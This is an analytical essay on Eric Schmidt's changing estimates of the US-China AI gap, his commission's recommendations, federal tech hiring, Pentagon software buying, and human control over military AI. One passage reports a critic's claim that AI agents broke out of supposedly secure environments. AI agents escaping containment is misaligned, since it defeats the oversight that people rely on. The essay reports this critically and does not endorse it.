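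Others saw chips as more of a constraint. At China's main AI conference that summer, practitioners described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the international leaders, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Both accounts can be true, because clever software may produce one excellent model on weak chips, but a company also needs chips to serve its customers and run its next experiments. A narrowing gap does not prove that the controls failed, since China might have caught up sooner without them.

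### His changing estimates of the gap

Schmidt had been warning about China for years. In November 2017 he predicted that America's lead would last five more years before China caught up "extremely quickly", according to *Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’* (2017). American companies were still ahead in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

His estimates have since changed. He told a Harvard audience in October 2023 that the United States was leading, then told the same forum in November 2024 that it was falling behind, as Mao and Patel (2024) reported in *The Harvard Crimson*. He pointed to China's greater supply of electricity. According to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said in a Bloomberg interview about a new book that he no longer thought China was two years or more behind, and that models such as Alibaba's Qwen had caught up or nearly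 caught up.

In written testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025, Schmidt said that the United States still had a lead, but a "fragile" one, and that China was "out-organizing us as a nation". He asked for far more electricity for data centres and for a technology council in the White House, ideally led by the vice president. "We are in a race, and we must win," he wrote. In his spoken remarks he warned that if China reached superintelligence first, the global balance of power would change in ways nobody could predict.

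Later that year he was less worried about China's chances. In September he said chip limits had constrained its pursuit of human-level AI. In December he warned that it might fall behind for lack of funding, Chang reported in *Schmidt says China’s AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*. In May 2026 he told the Washington expo that China was no more than six months behind. A year earlier he had thought the gap was one to two years.

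Schmidt's estimates of the gap changed partly because new Chinese models appeared every few months, and partly because some estimates measured models while others measured money or electricity. His latest figure is plausible. Chan, in testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, put the lag at several months or more. But Schmidt's advice to invest and hurry hardly changed as his estimates did, so his argument seems to depend less on the size of the gap than he suggests.

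In 2025, Schmidt described a hypothetical crisis in which a rival is about six months behind the United States in AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. The rival fears that it will never catch up once the leader's AI starts improving itself, so it turns to theft, sabotage and finally bombing. By Schmidt's own 2026 estimate, the real gap with China had reached about six months, the same as in that scenario.

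He made his most conciliatory remarks in San Francisco in October 2026. He repeated the six-month estimate but said that the competition was not zero-sum and that China was not America's enemy, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in that message, and it paraphrased him in Chinese, so his exact words may have been more guarded. SCSP had advertised its own expo that May with the line "The race is on. America is built to finish first", which still appears in its *Insights at the AI+ Expo*.

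### What would winning mean?

Schmidt told the members that "we need to win because we want America to win", which is circular. He offered several possible prizes, including military strength, the spread of American values, and "trillions of dollars of wealth for American firms". A country could gain one of these without the others, and he did not say how anyone would know the race was over.

Schmidt has a personal financial stake in AI's commercial success. He invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Fore (2026) reported in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* that he owns about 1% of the company, a stake that could be worth $20 billion if Anthropic goes public at its target value.

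The two countries may be pursuing different goals in AI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that calling the competition a race oversimplifies those goals, since America leads in software and large models that act as agents, while China leads in physical AI, such as robots. Chan likewise told Congress that China was taking a different approach. If so, a six-month gap between chatbots is a poor measure of who is ahead.

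A defender of Schmidt can answer that competition does not need an end point. Companies compete for customers indefinitely, and it still matters who supplies most of the world's AI and sets its technical standards. Different goals might even strengthen his case, since the United States could build the best models and still lose most foreign users to cheaper Chinese ones.

The charge that he overstates the threat is harder to settle. At the May 2026 expo, the moderator recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist, and asked whether AI had an equivalent. Schmidt talked about robots and training data and did not answer the question. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can test China's open models, whereas Soviet missiles were secret. China's shortage of chips and capital is good evidence that it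 will not dominate AI soon, but its progress despite that shortage suggests the United States should not be complacent.

Some critics think the race itself is the danger. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) pointed to AI agents that had broken out of supposedly secure environments, and argued that the United States and China should make safety a shared priority. Hyams sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails. If each government cuts corners because it expects the other to, both end up with less safe systems, whoever is ahead.

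Schmidt replied in 2023 that a pause would give China an advantage. That is a reasonable objection to America stopping alone, but not to an agreement that binds both countries. By May 2026 he was discussing such agreements. In CEOInterviews' *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), he compared them to OPEC, the oil producers' group, whose members gain by breaking their promises, and said that countries had no common rules for handling powerful models. He also recalled that Henry Kissinger, his friend and co-author, had pushed for unofficial talks with China because he feared that AI competition would cause instability. Schmidt had not proposed talking to China at the March 2023 hearing, but in his 2025 testimony he called official dialogue "crucial" to prevent bioterrorism and accidental escalation.

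## How did he want the government and the military to use AI?

Schmidt told Connolly that the government was "behind where it needs to be" in adopting AI for national security. He did not say how far behind, or whether he was comparing it with China, American companies or his commission's target of an "AI-ready" military by 2025. His written testimony barely covers the subject.

### How much of his commission's advice became law

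In March 2021 Lynch had chaired one of the subcommittees that heard the NSCAI's final recommendations. Two years later he asked Schmidt to grade the progress on them. Schmidt avoided giving a grade but said "about half" had been adopted, mainly in the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The commission had made this easy by drafting the legal text itself.

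The published tallies neither confirm nor refute his figure of "half". A former spokesperson told The Batch that lawmakers put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the 2021 defence act (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, 2021). The same article repeats Wired's claim that the commission's ideas had entered more than 190 laws in 2021, which cannot be right as stated because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year. Checking "half" also requires the total number of recommendations. Lynch spoke of 16 major ones, but 16 is the number of chapters in the report, and each chapter contained several recommendations.

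Schmidt gave a higher figure later in 2023 at an event run by SCSP and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. He said "something like two-thirds" of the commission's draft legislation was in the defence act, according to FDD's transcript, *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC*. Both estimates could be true, since only some of the recommendations needed legislation.

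Agencies also don't always carry out the laws Congress passes. At the FDD event, Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, joked that he had come to Congress believing that once you passed a law, "the thing happens". In early 2021, Congress told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to identify shortages of AI staff and create a job category for AI work. When Mace's subcommittee met in January 2024, she said OPM had done neither, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Toward an AI-Ready Workforce* (2024). Congress did, however, require the defense secretary to report every year on which of the commission's recommendations the department would adopt and to justify rejecting the others, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws.

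Schmidt's most expensive recommendation was $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research. He was still asking for it in late 2023, and a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer endorsed the figure in May 2024, but Congress did not provide the money.

### Finding and keeping technical staff

Schmidt told Lynch that the "largest omission" was training. He saw no progress in the way the government "hires and promotes technical people", and wanted a civilian academy modelled on the military ones. West Point charges no tuition, and its graduates owe the Army at least five years of active duty. *AI Commission Talks Digital Academy, Reserve Corps at House Subcommittee Hearing* (Edwards, 2022) describes the commission's proposed Digital Service Academy as an independent, accredited institution whose students would do civilian government work in return for free tuition. The commission also proposed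 a reserve corps, which Schmidt called a "watered down" academy, whose members would do technical work for the government for at least 38 days a year.

He also offered Lynch a simpler version, in which the federal government would pay state universities to run the training and students would serve in return. Congress had already authorised something similar in December 2022. The Defense Department's "Cyber and Digital Service Academy" is, despite its name, a scholarship programme at existing universities. Nobody has opened a separate academy of the kind the commission wanted.

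When Khanna asked about a service academy for technology, Schmidt answered about the military and was much less keen. He said the commission had "looked hard" at the idea, but the existing academies already had very good people. He said the armed forces then wasted them, because under the promotion rules a brilliant technologist might have to stand guard duty, "which is stupid". He preferred to change the rules, and praised "Secretary Brown in the Air Force" for trying to create a technical career path. (Charles Q. Brown was the Air Force's chief of staff, not its secretary.) In 2024 the Air Force brought back warrant officers for cyber and information technology. These specialists can advance without moving into general command jobs.

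The two answers can both be right if the civilian government lacks trained people and the military lacks careers for them. But at the FDD event Schmidt said many highly educated people were already waiting to serve. He said the government had not created jobs they could find, took a year to give them a security clearance and then would not give them a raise. He called this "an administrative problem". If he was right, academy graduates would run into the same obstacles, and fixing the hiring process should come first.

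Mądry thought people learn AI best by applying it to real problems. He had told the Defense Department that its lack of skills could become a strength if it tried AI on its own work, attracted people for three to five years, and then returned them to the civilian economy better trained. He also helped run a three-day MIT course on AI for national security leaders, half of which was about management. He thought "silly" organisational problems had left the department "completely crippled" in adopting AI.

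Learning to use AI on the job is riskier when the work involves deciding people's benefits claims. Hickok wanted the White House budget office to issue its long-delayed rules on how agencies use AI, a safeguard that Schmidt did not mention. The office issued them in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced them a year later but kept some requirements for high-impact uses, including testing before deployment.

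### Federal hiring since the hearing

The Biden administration's "AI Talent Surge" hired about 250 people in the year starting in October 2023, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Its US Digital Corps, a fellowship for entry-level technologists, had 70 people in its 2024 group. The Trump administration closed 18F, an in-house team of software experts, in March 2025 and renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

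In December 2025 OPM started hiring again through the US Tech Force, which offers early-career technologists two-year government jobs. OPM says technology companies help train the recruits and supply some of the managers. The target for the first group was 1,000 people. By May 2026 the programme had hired roughly 200, but only 10 had started work. On 17 November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said "just about 500" were at work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

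The delays support what Schmidt said at the FDD event, since OPM had found candidates faster than agencies could bring them in. FedScoop reported that the Energy Department's chief information officer complained of lengthy onboarding. Another official said the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. Kupor, a former venture capitalist, called federal hiring a "heavyweight process" in Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

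Tech Force is closer to Mądry's idea of short periods in government than to Schmidt's academy. In the summer of 2026, OPM built on Tech Force by launching War Force with the Pentagon as part of the same programme (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). War Force is meant to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). In August, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

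Newhouse (2026) reports in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that, after a year of pushing employees out, OPM returned to recruiting methods the Biden administration also used. The Digital Corps survived the cuts and graduated its largest class in July 2026. Robles (2026), in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, quotes Kupor telling the fellows, "This government has starved for talent." The government has about two million civilian employees, so 500 engineers amount to one in 4,000.

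### Why the government buys software badly

Khanna asked why the Defense Department, which had developed the internet and GPS, now struggled to adopt new technology. Schmidt replied that inventions had to go through a bureaucracy organised around 15-year purchases and complicated bidding among a few contractors.

A long cycle makes some sense for a warship. The Navy decides what it needs, companies bid, and the winner builds to a design that is very expensive to change halfway through. Software is cheap to change, and people often learn what they need only by using an early version. Software also needs constant repair as attackers find flaws and other systems change. A program that meets a 15-year-old specification is probably useless. Schmidt therefore wanted the military to treat software as a continuous process and to employ many more programmers "just fixing stuff".

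At the FDD event, Schmidt described asking a very senior general why he could not get 50 people to work on software. The general said he had tried, but "they were appropriated away from me", meaning that Congress had moved the money. Schmidt suggested spending 1% of an $800 billion defence budget on risky projects that would mostly fail, provided Congress agreed in advance to accept the failures. Gallagher replied that the law already allowed up to $1 billion for such risks, but that officials had never used it because they feared the committees that control spending.

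Schmidt's description was also slightly out of date by 2023. In 2019, while he chaired it, the Defense Innovation Board recommended changes to how the Pentagon buys software. In 2020, the Pentagon created a separate route for software programs, which are expected to deliver a usable first version within a year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that route the default in March 2025.

### Project Maven and the "final" decision

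Schmidt expected the military to use AI mainly for "sensing and analysis and not decision-making", at least for the moment. He told Greene that highly trained people spend their time "watching dumb screens", and that software could alert them when a tank moved. His example was Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's software picks out objects such as vehicles, and an analyst judges what they mean.

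Schmidt later credited the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board with recommendations that helped launch Maven. Google worked on the project, but after thousands of its employees protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew the contract. At the time, Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board and also sat on the board of Google's parent company.

Kweisi Mfume, a Maryland Democrat, asked what frightened the witnesses most about fallible algorithms. Schmidt said it was the loss of time to think. He also feared conflicting aims, where the human operator has one set of incentives, the developers have trained the computer for other outcomes, and society wants something else. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's transcript, he said AI was "not ready to make a final life critical decision" and might never be.

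The word "final" in this rule means that software may find a target, identify it and recommend an attack, as long as a person gives the order. But that person may know only what the software has reported. At the FDD event, Schmidt described a Ukrainian phone app that let civilians send in pictures and locations of Russian tanks. AI classified the pictures, which he called "an A.I. targeting decision", and a separate group then destroyed the tank. He gave the system much of the credit for stopping the Russian column that advanced in February 2022, though fuel shortages and ordinary ambushes also mattered. If the people firing have no time to check the classification, their approval does little to catch errors.

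The use of AI in targeting has since gone well beyond watching screens. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic's model generated proposed targets in the American campaign against Iran. The model ran on classified networks through software from Palantir, the defence technology company behind the Maven Smart System, a military platform. This use is within the limit Schmidt set, because proposing a target is not making the final decision.

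### The one-millisecond war

When Burchett asked how AI would affect relations with China, Schmidt described a scenario in which North Korea attacks the United States, China stops the war, and "the entire war took one millisecond". He called this "the ultimate threat of this technology".

He did not describe the weapons, but they would have to be mostly software, because a missile from North Korea takes about half an hour to reach the American mainland. Even then, the war could not literally be over in a millisecond, because light travels only 300 kilometres in that time and a signal from North Korea would need about 30 milliseconds to reach California. But it would still be over before anyone could react, since a person takes roughly 250 milliseconds just to press a button when a lamp comes on.

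In one possible version of the story, a North Korean program attacks American computer networks, and an American program detects the attack and strikes back. A Chinese program detects the exchange and disables the systems on both sides. Officials in the three capitals find out afterwards. This outcome is lucky, because the same automatic reactions could have widened the war if the Chinese program had classified the American response as an attack on China.

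Schmidt had told Connolly that AI could allow decisions "faster than the OODA loop". John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, used that name for a fighter pilot's cycle: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. A pilot who completes the cycle faster can act while the opponent is still responding to a situation that has already changed. Once computers observe and act in milliseconds, the person who orients and decides becomes the slowest part of the cycle. A side that removes that person gains an advantage, and its rival then has to do the same or stay slower, so both could end up with automatic systems that neither wanted.

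Human judgement has mattered in such moments. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to think, and he correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more.

Reliability is the other difficulty. A system that checks for an attack 1,000 times a second and is wrong once in a billion checks would raise a false alarm about every 12 days. Engineers can lower that error rate, but they cannot rehearse a war against an enemy's secret software. Schmidt told Burchett that he could not see how to make offensive and defensive systems reliable enough "to put them in charge", and that he had no good solution. Mądry shared the worry and added that something could go wrong while countries were merely preparing for such a war.

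### Can faster adoption and this warning go together?

The best case for Schmidt's position comes from the commission's 2021 appearance before Lynch. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) argued that facing machine-speed attacks without AI was "an invitation to disaster", since human operators could not keep up with drone swarms or cyberattacks. On this view, refusing to adopt AI leads to defeat rather than keeping humans in control. Adoption can also be selective, as when software watches video so that people have more time to make the decisions that remain theirs.

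Schmidt and colleagues also recommended limits. They wanted better testing of AI systems, talks with rivals about AI's effect on crises, and a public commitment that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They wanted Russia and China to make the same commitment. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The argument against his position is that faster sensing creates pressure for faster decisions. If software finds a hundred targets an hour, commanders will want help choosing among them, and then help approving the choice. A rival also cannot easily tell whether a fast defensive system could also be used to attack, so it speeds up its own systems. The Batch reported in 2021 that critics feared the commission's advice would drive an arms race.

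At the March 2023 hearing, Schmidt argued for faster adoption of AI and described the danger, but left out most of the safeguards he had proposed two years earlier. I think the two positions are consistent only if the limits come with the technology.

He restored some of them that autumn in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, a written statement for the Senate's AI Insight Forum. He predicted a "robotic war" in which a $5,000 drone could destroy a $5 million tank and ground forces would follow the machines. (Forbes reported a few weeks later that he was building a company to make attack drones.) He doubted that governments would restrict such weapons, but thought they could probably agree to require "meaningful human control", and he held that people had to remain responsible under the laws of war.

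He cited that month's meeting between Biden and Xi in California as evidence that such an agreement was possible. That was optimistic, since the two leaders had agreed only to hold talks on AI. He also warned that America could lose its military advantage "within the next decade" unless it adopted AI faster. The commission had used almost the same sentence in 2021, so the deadline was now about two years later.

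### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, adopted much of Schmidt's programme in an AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January. It was one of three memoranda the department issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth ordered the department to use special hiring and pay powers to attract technical staff. He also wanted three million military and civilian personnel to have access to leading AI models, with new versions arriving within 30 days of public release, far sooner than a 15-year cycle would allow.

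Hegseth was much less cautious than Schmidt. "The risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," he wrote. Imperfect alignment means that an AI system's behaviour does not fully match what people want from it, which is close to the conflict of aims that Schmidt described to Mfume. One of Hegseth's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps that end in a strike. He described this as decision support, so a human may still give the order.

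Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must clear away "blockers", and he created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The commission had asked for more testing, arguing that commanders would not use systems they could not trust. Hegseth did not mention the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But that rule is a department directive, not a statute, so the board might be able to waive it.

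Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, see the department's rapid adoption of AI as a change in who holds decision-making authority. Singh objects to the premise of an arms race because outsiders cannot measure who is ahead and the companies that supply the numbers profit from them. Like Hegseth, Congress has mostly pushed for faster adoption, with some checks. Its defence act for 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many meant to speed up adoption, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Others require standards for the military's use of AI and a committee of senior officials to set policy on future systems.

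### What Washington and Beijing have said about human control

In November 2026 Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

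These statements resemble the agreement Schmidt had hoped for in 2023, but they are weaker than they sound. A human is "involved" whether an officer approves each target on a list or switches on an automatic defence and leaves it to run unsupervised. Only the second is possible in a war that lasts milliseconds. Compliance would also be difficult to check, because a weapon that waits for approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. North Korea, which starts the war in Schmidt's scenario, has made no such promise.
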